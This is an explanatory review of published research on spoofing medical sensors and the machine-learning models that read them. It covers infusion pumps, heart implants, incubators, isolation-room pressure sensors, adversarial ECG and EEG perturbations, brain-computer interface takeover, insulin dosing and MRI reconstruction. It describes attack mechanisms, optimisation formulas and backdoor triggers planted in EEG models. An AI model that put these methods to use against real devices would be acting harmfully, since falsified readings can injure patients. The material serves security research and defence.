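Both pumps had a drop counter, a clip that fits around the clear chamber where the fluid drips. It shines infrared light through the chamber onto a detector. Each falling drop blocks some of the light, and the pump counts the dips in the detector's output.

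An attacker can hide drops by saturating the detector with light. Filling in each drop's dip instead would require knowing exactly when the drop will fall and how much light it will block. Suppose the detector normally receives 60 units of light, a drop blocks 20 of them, and the output cannot rise above 100. Without an attack, the output falls from 60 to 40 whenever a drop passes. If the attacker adds 80 units, the detector receives 140 units between drops and 120 during a drop, but its output stays at 100, so the drop causes no dip.

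Switching the extra light on and off instead makes the pump count drops that never fell, because the sensor's output falls each time the light goes off. Park and colleagues extracted the software from a processor in one pump and found that the software counted a drop whenever the output fell far enough below a running average. The pump did not check for outside light or a saturated detector.

This pump used the count to correct its own speed, so it ran faster when drops seemed to be missing and slower when there seemed to be too many. The researchers collected the fluid in a measuring cylinder over ten-minute runs. Hiding the drops made the pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount at the lowest of three rates and about twice the intended amount at the middle rate. It made no difference at the highest rate.

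False drops made the pump deliver too little. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the amount delivered, putting it at 0.65 times the intended dose in one place and about 45% less than intended in another. The true shortfall was probably between a third and a half.

The researchers could also saturate the other pump's detector, but that pump kept running at the set rate. False drops did slow it down. An attacker who controls a sensor's output may therefore still fail to control the device, because the effect depends on how the device uses the reading. Manufacturers add drop counters to make dosing more accurate, but a pump that relied only on its motor speed would have been immune to this attack.

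Cruder versions of the attack set off an alarm on the more vulnerable pump, and the researchers had to study how the pump responded before they could avoid triggering it. Under one published set of safety requirements, a pump must sound an alarm if the measured flow is more than 10% too high for over 15 minutes, but this is little help when the attacker controls the measurement.

In most tests, the light source was about 10 centimetres from the detector. Park and colleagues also deceived a drop counter from 12 metres, but they noted that a narrow beam is hard to aim at such a small target. Anyone who walked through the beam would interrupt the attack.

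### Wires that act as antennas

Electromagnetic waves produce voltages in wires, and the leads of a heart monitor are long wires attached to a very sensitive amplifier. Heart devices filter out signals much faster than a heartbeat, but the filters must let through anything that varies at the speed of a heartbeat, so an attacker can send a field that varies this slowly. Ordinary wires pick up slow fields poorly, so the attacker needs a stronger transmitter or has to come closer.

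Foo Kune and colleagues used an antenna to send a false heartbeat to an electrocardiogram (ECG) monitor. The monitor was connected to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping effectively, but it reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute, the rate of the false heartbeat. With a real patient, a doctor who trusted that reading could miss a cardiac arrest.

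High-frequency interference had no visible effect on the monitor, evidently because the filters removed it, even though it produced a voltage in the leads about ten times the size of the heart's signal. The conditions of the successful test also favoured the attacker, because two of the leads, which would be stuck to the skin on a patient, were disconnected and lay within 5 centimetres of the antenna.

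The group then tested one pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, which can also pace the heart. In its usual settings, a pacemaker sends a pulse only when it detects no natural heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can stop it from pacing. The table shows the distances at which pacing stopped.

| Set-up | Devices tested | Greatest distance at which pacing stopped (median for each device) |
|---|---|---|
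| Device and leads in open air | 4 | 0.68–1.57 m |
| Device and leads under salt water | 4 | Pacing never stopped |
| Only the tips of the leads in salt water | 2 | 3–5 cm |
| Device inside a synthetic human body | 1 | 8 cm |

A defibrillator gives a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm. One of the three defibrillators tested gave a shock in response to a false fibrillation signal from up to 1.67 metres away in open air, but it gave none in salt water.

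These devices measure the difference in voltage between two conductors in the lead. When the researchers dipped the tips in salt water, which conducts electricity roughly as body fluids do, the interference produced only a very small difference. For one defibrillator tested both in open air and in a synthetic body, the distance at which interference worked fell from 1.57 metres in air to 8 centimetres in the body. An open-air test of an implant can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a patient.

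Foo Kune and colleagues did not believe their findings revealed an urgent public health risk. A stronger transmitter would reach further, and they ran only two trials in the synthetic body. The results are also weak evidence of how well newer implants resist interference, because the three devices with known dates were from 2005 to 2007.

### Fast interference that leaves a constant error

A filter can remove fast interference only while it is still fast. An amplifier can turn part of it into a constant voltage first, because no amplifier enlarges every signal in exact proportion. A simple description of its output is

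v_out = A·v + B·v²

where A is the intended amplification and B is a small imperfection. Suppose the interference swings between +10 and −10. The swings cancel out in the first term, but v² is 100 at both extremes and never negative, so they don't cancel in the second. For a smooth wave of height V, written V cos(ωt), the second term is

B·V² cos²(ωt) = B·V²/2 + (B·V²/2) cos(2ωt)

The cosine term has an even higher frequency than the original wave, and the next filter removes it. The remaining term, B·V²/2, is constant. This effect is called rectification, and in a thermistor circuit the constant term looks exactly like a real change in the baby's temperature.

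Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used rectification against ten devices that measure or control temperature. Real amplifiers gave an attacker more control than the formula suggests, because changing the frequency of the interference could make the same circuit read too high or too low.

One of the ten was an infant incubator. In the mode the researchers tested, a thermistor measures the baby's skin temperature, and the incubator warms or cools the cabin to keep that temperature at a preset value. The table shows how far they could shift the measured skin temperature.

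| Position of the antenna | Largest false rise | Largest false fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away, in the open | 8.5°C | 4.3°C |
| 2 m away, in the open | 4.2°C | 1.8°C |
| In the next room, behind a wall 15 cm thick | 3.4°C | 4.5°C |

The incubator then acted on these readings. When the measured temperature was too low, it heated the cabin to 38.5°C in less than ten minutes. When the measured temperature was too high, the cabin cooled from 36°C to 29°C, close to the temperature of the room. It took about half an hour to fall below 32°C. Tu and colleagues warn that such temperatures can cause serious complications or death in newborns.

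The researchers achieved both results without setting off the incubator's automatic temperature alarms. One of those alarms compares the skin reading with the preset temperature, so it relies on the reading that the attacker has falsified. A nurse with a separate thermometer would discover the problem, but the usual recommendation is to check a stable baby every four hours. Nurses may also miss an alarm that does sound. In a fatal accident that Tu and colleagues mention, an incubator overheated and the nurses did not hear its alarm over the noise of the ward.

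In the table, moving the antenna from one metre to two cut the constant error only to about half. In open space it should fall to a quarter, because the error grows with V², which is proportional to the power that reaches the circuit, and this power falls with the square of the distance. Reflections from walls and furniture could explain the difference. The amplifier could also explain it, because the error in the group's test circuits grew less than proportionally when the interference was strong.

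The researchers estimated the longest distance in the paper's incubator results, 5.8 metres for a change of half a degree, from the inverse-square rule and did not measure it. Applying the rule to the 4.2-degree change at two metres gives the same figure (2 × √(4.2/0.5) ≈ 5.8). Since the measurements between one and two metres did not follow the rule closely, the real limit could be quite different.

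Results also varied widely between devices. The group could change the reading by half a degree from 25 centimetres away on a 3D printer, and from an estimated 16.2 metres away on a cheap consumer controller. A type of sensor that is safe in one product may be vulnerable in another. The researchers found no stable change when they transmitted from a distance to one circuit with a metal resistance sensor, but the consumer controller, which had the longest estimated range, used the same general type of sensor. The wiring, shielding and amplifier around the sensor seem to matter at least as much as the sensor itself.

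From half a metre away, the researchers also made a storage thermometer of the kind used for vaccines show 49°C or 20°C when the true temperature was 26°C. Someone could use this to make a pharmacy throw away good vaccine, or to hide a refrigerator failure.

### A fast tone that looks like a heartbeat

Interference can also become a false signal at the converter, which measures the voltage only at certain moments and misses what happens in between. Suppose a converter takes 1,000 measurements a second and receives a tone of 1,001 hertz, or 1,001 cycles a second. Between one measurement and the next, the tone completes one full cycle and a thousandth of another. Each measurement therefore catches it very slightly later in its cycle. For measurement number k,

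cos(2π × 1,001 × k/1,000) = cos(2πk + 2πk/1,000) = cos(2πk/1,000)

Adding a whole number of full cycles, 2πk, to the tone's phase at each sample doesn't change its value. The samples are therefore the same as those of a tone with one cycle a second, or 60 a minute, which is a normal resting heart rate. This effect, called aliasing, also makes a car's wheels seem to turn slowly in a film.

Software can't filter out the false tone after conversion, because a real one-hertz tone would produce the same numbers. Only a filter in front of the converter can stop it. If that filter is missing or too weak, an attacker can transmit high-frequency waves, which short wires pick up well, and still produce a signal as slow as a heartbeat. Foo Kune and colleagues explain how this could work in principle, but in their tests on the ECG monitor and the implants, the successful signals were already slow when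 transmitted.

### Sound that shakes a pressure sensor

Some sensors have moving parts, and sound can shake them. A common type of pressure sensor has a thin diaphragm that bends when the pressures on its two sides differ. Like a child on a swing, the diaphragm has a natural frequency,

f = (1/2π) × √(stiffness / moving mass)

Sound at the diaphragm's resonant frequency makes its movement build up, so the diaphragm bends much further than it would for an equally loud sound at another pitch. Manufacturers and users normally avoid this resonance by measuring only pressures that change much more slowly.

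Hospitals use such sensors in isolation rooms for patients with airborne infections. Ventilation keeps the pressure in the room slightly lower than in the corridor, so that air flows in and keeps germs from escaping. In the United States, the difference must be at least 2.5 pascals. Ordinary air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, so the sensor has to detect a difference of about one part in 40,000.

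Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested eight of these sensors from five manufacturers and found that six resonated at audible pitches. Their university, UCI (2022), reported that all eight were susceptible, but the paper's count is six.

Resonance alone was not enough to affect a room, because a vibrating diaphragm moves both ways and the ventilation reacts too slowly to follow it. The researchers had to design a sound that shifted the sensor's average reading, and they hid it in music so people nearby would not notice it. If the reported pressure is too low, the ventilation may let in more air until the real pressure in the room is higher than in the corridor.

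Barua and colleagues shifted the pressure reading by 2.5 pascals from about 7 centimetres away. Many installed sensors connect to the room through a tube, and a tube one metre long reduced that distance to about 2.5 centimetres. The researchers report producing false pressures of 12 to 33 pascals with a sound they designed. They also demonstrated the attack in a working negative-pressure room at a bioresearch facility.

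So the attacker would need to put a loudspeaker almost against the opening of the tube. That is possible, since these openings are often in plain sight on a wall or ceiling and the attacker needs access only once. But the attacker could not do this from a distance, such as from the car park.

### Would a model be deceived too?

None of these experiments tested a machine-learning model. The drop-counting software used a threshold, the pacemaker paced unless it detected a beat, and the incubator compared a temperature with a preset value. We can't infer from the results how often a model would give a wrong diagnosis, but they show that false readings can reach the point where a model would receive them.

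A model could be harder to deceive than a fixed rule. The pump counted any deep enough dip as a drop, but a model that examined the whole shape of each dip might reject an unnatural one. A model could also be easier to deceive if it had learned to rely on small details of a signal that no fixed rule uses.

The effect of a false reading depends largely on how the software prepares the signal. Programs that analyse heart recordings often subtract the average voltage first, which removes a constant error like the one that made the incubator overheat, but not the false one-hertz tone. A model that uses body temperature to warn of an infection, however, would receive the whole constant error.

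An attacker has much less control over a sensor's readings than over a file, in which they can set each value separately, but they can still produce recognisable patterns. Tu and colleagues spelled out "HI" in the temperature record of a sensor one metre away. Foo Kune and colleagues used radio waves to send music into a webcam's microphone circuit, and a song-recognition service identified it. The false fibrillation signal that made a defibrillator give a shock was a recording of a real episode, so a complicated waveform got through that device's filters, at least in open air. This may or may not be enough control to mislead models that read heart, brain or glucose signals.

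Giving a model several sensors may protect it from false readings less than expected. Tu and colleagues found that the same interference shifted the readings of two temperature sensors in a laboratory heating chamber in a similar way, even though they were in different places and one was behind an extra metal panel. A model that treated their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a false temperature. Two sensors that work on different principles would be harder to shift together.

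### From the bench to the ward

The incubator experiment is the strongest evidence of danger to a patient, because a complete medical device acted on the false readings and its cabin reached harmful temperatures. The attack also worked from the next room. But the experiment involved only one model of incubator, and others may have better shielding. The pump experiment is almost as convincing, although half of the attack had no effect on one of the two pumps. For fully implanted heart devices, the evidence suggests the danger is low, because the body blocks most of the interference.

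All these attacks took preparation. The researchers had the devices in front of them and could try different signals until something worked. Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker can at first see the temperature display or an indicator light, to check that the attack is having an effect. They also found that the best frequency for the incubator changed slightly when they moved the antenna. A signal tuned on a bench might therefore be less effective in a ward with different walls, furniture and equipment.

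A stronger transmitter could make up for some of this, but it would be larger and harder to hide. It might also disturb other equipment in the room, which could lead staff to look for a cause.

An attacker who could hide a malicious circuit in the sensor before the hospital installs it, as in *SenTrojan*, might avoid many of these difficulties, because the attack would not depend on existing weaknesses in the wiring or the amplifier.

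## Can false heart, brain, pulse or glucose signals mislead the model that reads them?

Researchers have aimed radio waves at brain-recording equipment to type letters of their choice on a virtual keyboard and to crash a drone. Physical attacks on models that read heartbeats look much weaker. In one experiment, a false signal produced the chosen diagnosis for more than half of the heartbeats in stored data, but for only about one in ten when the researchers fed the signal into a live recording through a wire. Much of the danger from a false glucose reading comes from automatic insulin pumps, which act on the reading and then check the result with the same sensor.

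### Acting while the signal is being recorded

The attacker in the pharmacy can take a week to design a sticker because the mole will look much the same by then. A heartbeat lasts about a second, and nobody knows the exact shape and timing of the next one. Someone who interferes with a live recording therefore has to add a signal prepared in advance, without knowing where in the heartbeat's cycle it will land, a position engineers call the phase.

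Adding a false signal at the wrong point in the heartbeat can spoil an attack. On an electrocardiogram, each beat has a tall, narrow spike with lower waves before and after it. Some programs rescale every beat so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. A false bump of height 0.4 doesn't affect this scale if it lands between the spikes. If it lands on top of a spike, the highest point becomes 1.4, and rescaling shrinks the rest of the beat by more than a quarter. The model then receives a different shape from the one the attacker designed.

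The false part of a signal also has to look as if it came from a body. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) drew the same numbers as a strip of grey shades and as a line, and a small change was much easier to see in the line. Limits on the size of a perturbation, such as an L∞ bound, are therefore a poor way to keep changes to heart recordings hard to see. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that projected gradient descent, the standard attack method, left square steps in the trace that no heart produces.

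Smoothing removes such steps, but it can erase the attack as well, just as lens blur erased the fine checkerboard. Han and colleagues solved this by smoothing during the search instead of afterwards. Their program adjusts a rough list of values θ, but the model only ever receives the smoothed version:

x_adv = x + (1/m) Σ (θ ∗ Kᵢ),  for i = 1 to m

Here x is the true recording, and θ ∗ Kᵢ is θ with each point replaced by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, exp(−j²/2σ²), where j is the distance from the central point and σ sets the width of the curve. The formula combines m such averages of different widths. Because the program calculates the loss from the smoothed signal, it can only find perturbations that still work after smoothing.

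Chen and colleagues instead penalised roughness, which they measured as

roughness(δ) = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

If a perturbation alternates between +10 and −10, the differences between neighbouring values are +20 and −20, so the roughness is 400. A constant shift or a steady slope has a roughness of 0. Chen and colleagues showed people online two altered recordings, one made with this penalty and one with an L2 penalty, and asked which looked more like the original. Participants chose the one made with this penalty in 81% of trials.

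To deal with unknown timing, attackers can use expectation over transformation again, averaging over positions in time instead of camera angles. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, searched for a short signal a that maximises

E[ log P( target | b + shift(a, s) ) ] − λ Σ M(f) · |F(a, f)|,  summed over frequencies f

E is the average over random heartbeats b and random delays s, because the attacker doesn't know the shape or timing of the next beat. P is the probability that the model gives to the false diagnosis. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes false signals at frequencies that the monitor's filters remove, so that the search doesn't rely on parts of the signal that will never reach the model. F(a, f) is the strength of the false signal at frequency f, and M(f) is 1 if the filters remove that frequency and 0 if they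 let it through.

Ono and colleagues also had to limit the false signal's height. The software they targeted finds the spikes in a recording and uses them to cut it into single beats, which the model then classifies. The software would count a tall false spike as an extra heartbeat, causing errors that the attacker could not predict.

### Heart recordings altered in a file

Han and colleagues tested their smoothed perturbations on a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular rhythms. The competition's 8,528 recordings each came from a single pair of electrodes and lasted between 9 seconds and about a minute. The network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. It was right about 88% of the time on the three kinds of rhythm. The perturbations changed its diagnosis for 74% of the test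 recordings it had classified correctly.

Two clinicians then compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs, so they thought the diagnosis had changed in only 1.4%. When asked to pick out the original, they succeeded in 62% of pairs with smoothed changes and 95% of pairs with ordinary ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Specialists could therefore sometimes detect the smoothed changes, but these changes hardly affected how they read the heartbeat.

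The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). The 74% covers every kind of changed answer, although Medical Xpress (2020) described it as normal recordings that the network mistook for atrial fibrillation. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the goal of the attack was to make the network classify them as normal, which is a more dangerous mistake than the reverse.

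The researchers did not inject any signals at the electrodes in this study. The program computed each perturbation for one finished recording, which a physical attacker would not have. Medical Xpress reported that the researchers thought the attack would be difficult to repeat on a real device because it would require direct access.

Han and colleagues added random noise to the altered recordings and smoothed the perturbations again. This still produced working attacks for 87.6% of the recordings they had already attacked successfully, so an attacker's equipment might not need to reproduce the signal perfectly. But small random errors are a milder test than adding the whole signal half a beat too late.

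In a simulation, Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation from one recording, filtered it, shifted it by random amounts and added it to 100 other recordings. For every combination of true and false diagnosis, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of cases on average.

These high rates depended on assumptions that favored the attacker, who knew everything about the model, knew which kind of rhythm the victim had, and added a signal 30 seconds long. Success usually fell a lot when the signal covered less of the recording. Chen and colleagues also tested only recordings that the model had already classified correctly. They said they could not carry out a physical attack because they lacked equipment such as a patient simulator.

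In their test, three cardiologists gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, but those recordings came from a separate attack on stored files. The test therefore does not show that anyone would overlook an injected, shift-tolerant signal. Those signals had to be large enough to work on recordings the attacker had never seen.

### False heartbeats through a wire

Ono and colleagues tested a physical attack on one healthy volunteer. They attached electrodes to the volunteer's chest and connected a circuit that measured the rhythm of the heartbeat for a few seconds, then produced false signals with the same spacing and added them to the true signal just before the converter. One false signal was meant to make the classifier report early beats from the heart's upper chambers, and the other early beats from its lower chambers. The researchers made ten two-minute recordings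 with each false signal, adding it 40 times per recording, and ten with neither.

| Type of false beat | Success when added to stored heartbeats | Extra beats of that type per 40 injections, live |
|---|---|---|
| Early beat, upper chambers | 65.4% | About 5 |
| Early beat, lower chambers | 56.2% | About 3 |

Even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled about 7.8% of the volunteer's heartbeats, or roughly 12 per recording, all as early beats from the upper chambers, so five more errors would not stand out much. The test had only one volunteer, so it is also uncertain how well the result would hold for other people.

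The second signal did more damage than the table shows. With it, the classifier labelled only about 113 of some 161 beats as normal, compared with about 139 of 150 in the untouched recordings. The signal caused dozens of wrong labels per recording, but only about three were the label the researchers wanted. That might be enough for an attacker who wants a healthy patient to appear ill in some way, but it would not be enough for one who needs a particular diagnosis.

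Ono and colleagues blame part of the difference between stored and live heartbeats on equipment noise and imprecise timing. Their circuit matched the false signal's length to the average heartbeat, but real heartbeats vary in length. Some false signals also landed on a spike and changed the scale of the whole beat.

Conditions otherwise favoured the attack, because the researchers knew the model completely and connected directly to the circuit, avoiding the losses a radio signal would suffer on its way to the leads. They concluded that hospital staff would be the most plausible attackers, since staff can handle the device and might have access to details of the model. Staff could also keep other people from examining the trace, which is noisy enough to make an ECG specialist suspicious.

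A patient might prefer to hide an irregular rhythm, for example to avoid paying for treatment. Ono and colleagues think this would be possible with a different target, but they did not test it. Hiding the rhythm may not require a designed perturbation. Foo Kune and colleagues made a monitor report a normal pulse by overwhelming the true signal with a false heartbeat, so a strong enough recording of a healthy heart might make a model do the same. However, Chen and colleagues point out that heart recordings are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. Software that compared the new recording with the patient's earlier ones could detect that it came from somebody else.

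### Taking over a brain-computer interface

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. The signals are measured in microvolts (thousandths of a millivolt) and are far weaker than the heart's signal at the skin. Doctors use EEGs to diagnose epilepsy, and brain-computer interfaces use them to turn brain activity into commands, usually with a machine-learning model.

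Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, describe two signals that let people type this way. One is the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare event, such as when the letter a person is waiting for lights up. The other is the brain's response to steady flicker. If each letter on a screen flickers at a different rate, the rate that appears in the EEG reveals which letter the person is looking at. Wu and colleagues note that such spellers may be the only way for some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis, to communicate without using their muscles.

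Many attacks on these models are digital. IEEE SMC (2021), an engineering society, describes small perturbations that, when added to a recorded response, make both kinds of speller output a letter the attacker chooses. *Perturbing BEAMs* attacked models for diagnosing epilepsy by changing maps of brain activity computed from the EEG. That is further from a physical attack, because an attacker at the electrodes can only change the voltages, and there may be no voltages that produce the altered map.

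*EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a perturbation that would be easier to produce with real equipment, a series of narrow pulses. Timing also matters less because the pulses repeat. If there is a pulse every fifth of a second, any one-second piece of the recording contains five, wherever it begins. But the pulses work only if the attacker had access to the model's training data long before the recording and added examples containing them, so that the model learned to give a certain answer whenever they appear.

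*Radio interference on a watermelon.* In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) put EEG electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp, and aimed an antenna at it from about a metre away. The amplifier turned the radio interference into a slow false signal because it had the same kind of imperfection that was exploited in the incubator attack. The researchers recorded this signal, scaled it to match a public set of EEG recordings, and simulated an attack by adding it to those recordings with software.

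The models classified each recording as showing a seizure or not. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the six models. The last column is for random noise limited to the frequency range of theta waves, a slow natural brain rhythm.

| Model | No injection | Smooth wave | Square wave | Noise like theta waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2% | 47.2% | 50.4% | 67.2% |
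| Decision tree | 97.6% | 88.0% | 81.6% | 61.6% |
| Random forest | 99.2% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 20.0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.2% | 36.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |

The published accuracy and precision imply that the convolutional network labelled every recording a seizure when it received the theta-like noise. One test recording in five showed a seizure, so its accuracy was 20% and all its errors were false alarms. With the smooth and square waves, it also raised many false alarms but missed no seizures. This is probably because seizures involve unusually strong electrical activity, and the interference made the signal in every recording stronger.

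So the experiment is evidence that interference could lead to unnecessary treatment, but much weaker evidence that it could hide a seizure. The strength of this evidence is also uncertain, because the researchers chose how much to scale the interference before adding it. However, the attack required no knowledge of the models, and noise that resembles a brain rhythm is hard to filter out without removing part of the true signal.

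*Control of working interfaces.* In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) carried out the whole attack physically. They transmitted radio waves whose strength rose and fell like a brain signal, and the EEG equipment picked them up. The attack worked on a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. It let the researchers enter any character on a virtual keyboard, crash a drone and make a meditation program report a false calm state.

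This is the best evidence that an attacker can control an EEG interface without touching its data, though it is weaker evidence about medical diagnosis. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues warn that such signals could cause serious misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests, but their demonstrations involved a speller, a drone and meditation. Some interfaces simply measure the strength of one rhythm, which is easier to fake than the pattern by which a model recognises epilepsy.

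The flicker spellers might be open to an even simpler physical attack that doesn't touch the equipment. If somebody added a flickering light to the user's view, the electrodes would correctly record the brain's response to it, and the software could then mistake that response for the user's choice of letter.

A September 2026 preprint sorts attacks on brain-computer interfaces into five types, whose initials spell NERVE. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), by one of the preprint's authors, describes them as forging a plausible brain signal, shifting a signal in time, replaying an earlier one, exploiting unprotected radio links and software, and planting a model with a hidden trigger. In a game from a 2024 competition, the researchers took over three tasks (moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair and operating an ice machine with a robotic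 arm) in about eight seconds.

The replay attack is digital because it sends earlier data over the device's wireless link, after the electrodes have recorded the signal. The hidden trigger could be physical, since it can look like a blink, a muscle twitch or interference from the mains, but the attacker must first get the altered model into the system. Shifting the signal later by a fraction of a second can move the useful part of the brain's response outside the period that the model examines. According to Madhavapeddy, nobody has published a defence against this.

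| Work | What the attacker changed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE SMC | Recorded brain responses | Digital |
| Meng and colleagues | Training data, and later the input, with narrow pulses | Digital |
| Hossen and colleagues | Seizure recordings, with real radio interference added by software | Simulated, using a physical measurement |
| Armengol-Urpi and colleagues | The signal reaching EEG equipment in use | Physical |
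| Madhavapeddy | Forged, shifted and replayed signals, software and models | Mostly digital |

Developers cannot rely on a mathematical guarantee to rule out all such attacks. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports that a digital attack lowered the accuracy of EEGNet, a network often used in brain-computer interfaces, by 25.7% while the network still passed a formal robustness check.

### A pulse measured by camera

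A camera can measure a pulse without touching the patient. Each heartbeat briefly increases the amount of blood in the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light, and software looks for a regular change in the brightness of the face. The software normally assumes that the lighting stays constant. If it does not, the camera records the product of two changes:

brightness = light × share of light that the skin reflects

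Let the pulse change the skin's reflection by 0.5% and a flickering lamp change the light by 1%. With f for the heart rate and g for the rate of the flicker, the brightness is proportional to

(1 + 0.005 cos 2πft)(1 + 0.01 cos 2πgt) ≈ 1 + 0.005 cos 2πft + 0.01 cos 2πgt

The false pulse is twice as strong as the true one, so software that picks the strongest regular change will report the lamp's rate. An attacker could produce the same effect digitally by brightening and darkening the frames of a stored video.

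Blurring or shrinking the picture leaves this perturbation intact, because it affects the whole face in the same way. Its timing also matters little if the software measures only the pulse rate, not the moment each beat begins.

But the lamp would also make the wall behind the patient flicker, so software could measure the flicker there and subtract it from the face signal, unless the attacker lit only the face. Software could also compare colours, because blood absorbs green light more strongly than red, while a white lamp changes both about equally. A coloured lamp could imitate the pulse better, but the attacker would have to match how the camera and the skin respond to each colour. A fingertip sensor is harder to deceive with a lamp because it has its own light and the finger blocks most of the light in the room.

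### From a false glucose reading to an insulin dose

A closed-loop insulin system measures glucose every few minutes, forecasts future levels and adjusts the dose. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) report that the closed-loop systems on the market did not use machine learning. Some used a mathematical model to predict the effect of different doses, and Mitra and colleagues expected later systems to use machine learning. Software that recommends insulin doses, such as d-Nav, already uses machine learning. d-Nav takes readings that a patient types in or that a glucose meter or sensor sends automatically.

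A forecast can magnify a false reading. The simplest kind extends the latest trend in a straight line. If r is the latest reading, r₀ the one before it, Δt the time between them and h how far ahead the system looks, then

forecast = r + (h/Δt)(r − r₀)

An error e that appears only in the latest reading changes the forecast by e(1 + h/Δt), because it affects both the level and the trend.

For example, a person's glucose might be steady at 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is also the system's target. The system takes a reading every ten minutes and forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the latest reading is 40 mg/dL too high, the forecast is 40 × (1 + 3) = 160 mg/dL too high, or 270. If one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the system calculates a dose of (270 − 110)/40 = 4 units for somebody who needs none. Those four units could lower glucose by 160 mg/dL,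 which exceeds the person's actual level of 110.

Real systems limit the dose and smooth the readings, and a learned forecasting model may react less to a sudden jump. A false rise that builds slowly would avoid the exaggerated trend.

What happens next depends on whether the false reading still follows the body. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore food, the body's own regulation and the trend, and let the system subtract insulin that has not yet taken effect:

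dose = (reading − target)/40 − insulin still active

If the sensor always reads 40 too high, it shows 150 when the true glucose is 110, and the system gives one unit of insulin. This lowers the true glucose to 70 and the reading to 110. The system then stops because the reading has reached the target. The patient's glucose stays 40 below the target, at the lower end of the normal range, but the error does not grow.

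The overdose does grow if the reading is stuck at 150 whatever happens in the body. The first unit lowers the true glucose to 70, but the sensor still shows 150. Once that insulin is no longer active, the system has nothing to subtract from the next dose. It gives a second unit, which lowers the true glucose to 30, a life-threatening level. The infusion pump with the saturated drop counter had a similar problem, since running faster never restored the missing drops to the count.

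If the system learns from its patient's data, false readings could cause harm even after they stop. Insulin would appear in its records to have had little effect, so the system might plan larger doses for the following days.

The direction of the error also matters. If the sensor reads too low, the system withholds insulin and the patient's glucose gradually rises. If it reads too high, the system may give insulin, which can't be removed once it is in the body. Sugar or another treatment can counteract it, but a sleeping patient may not notice the problem in time.

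### Drugs, pressure and altered data

Glucose sensors also give false readings when nobody is attacking them. Paracetamol can react at the electrode of some sensors and raise the reading until the body clears the drug. Lying on a sensor can lower the reading because the pressure disturbs the fluid and blood supply around it. The reading recovers after the person rolls over.

The drug's effect resembles the constant error in the example and could lead to too much insulin. Pressure on the sensor usually causes the safer mistake, in which the pump pauses. An attacker could cause either error without electronics or knowledge of the model, but would need to give the person the drug or press on the sensor they wear. The size of the error would also vary with the sensor and the person, so an attacker would struggle to aim for a particular dose.

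Attackers who can reach the data have more control. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 medical devices that use machine learning, five of them for diabetes, and judged that attackers could inject false data into 11 of them through connected equipment. They based this on the devices' designs and known weaknesses in the equipment, so it does not mean that anyone has successfully attacked all 11. Many of the entry points they list are digital, including phone software, Bluetooth links and cloud services. An attacker who changes the glucose value at one of these points can hold it at exactly 150, which would be difficult with a drug or an antenna.

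Bad measurements are already a common source of problems in medical devices that use machine learning. In a study of problems reported to the FDA for these devices, more than 80% of the events involved missing or wrong input data.

It may be harder to make a system give a particular wrong answer when it combines several measurements. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) digitally altered data from eight types of device, including glucose, blood pressure and oxygen monitors, which a model used together to recognise 11 conditions and activities. The attacks lowered the model's accuracy by up to about 32%, but attempts to make it report a particular condition succeeded only about 20% of the time. Ono and colleagues' false heartbeats also caused errors more easily than they produced a chosen result.

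## Can a scanner be made to deliver a misleading image?

CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners collect X-ray intensities, radio signals or echoes, and a computer constructs an image from them, whereas a camera records a picture that a lens projects onto its sensor. An attacker can put something in the scanner's view, change the measurements or the settings used to turn them into an image, or alter the finished image on its way to the hospital archive. The best-known hospital experiment used the last method, so it was a digital attack.

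### From measurements to a picture

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, describe CT and MRI with the same equation:

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the true picture of the inside of the body, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. A represents only the physics of the scan and the choice of measurements. In CT, each value in y depends on how much of the X-ray beam the body absorbs along one line. In MRI, each value gives the strength of one wave pattern across the whole picture, so changing a single raw value adds faint stripes everywhere. Reconstruction means working back from y to x.

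Reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements can magnify errors in them. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the scanner measures x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.1x₂. If both pixels are 50, the measurements are 100 and 105. If an error of about 1% turns the 105 into 106, the only image that fits has pixels of 40 and 60, so an edge appears in an area that was even.

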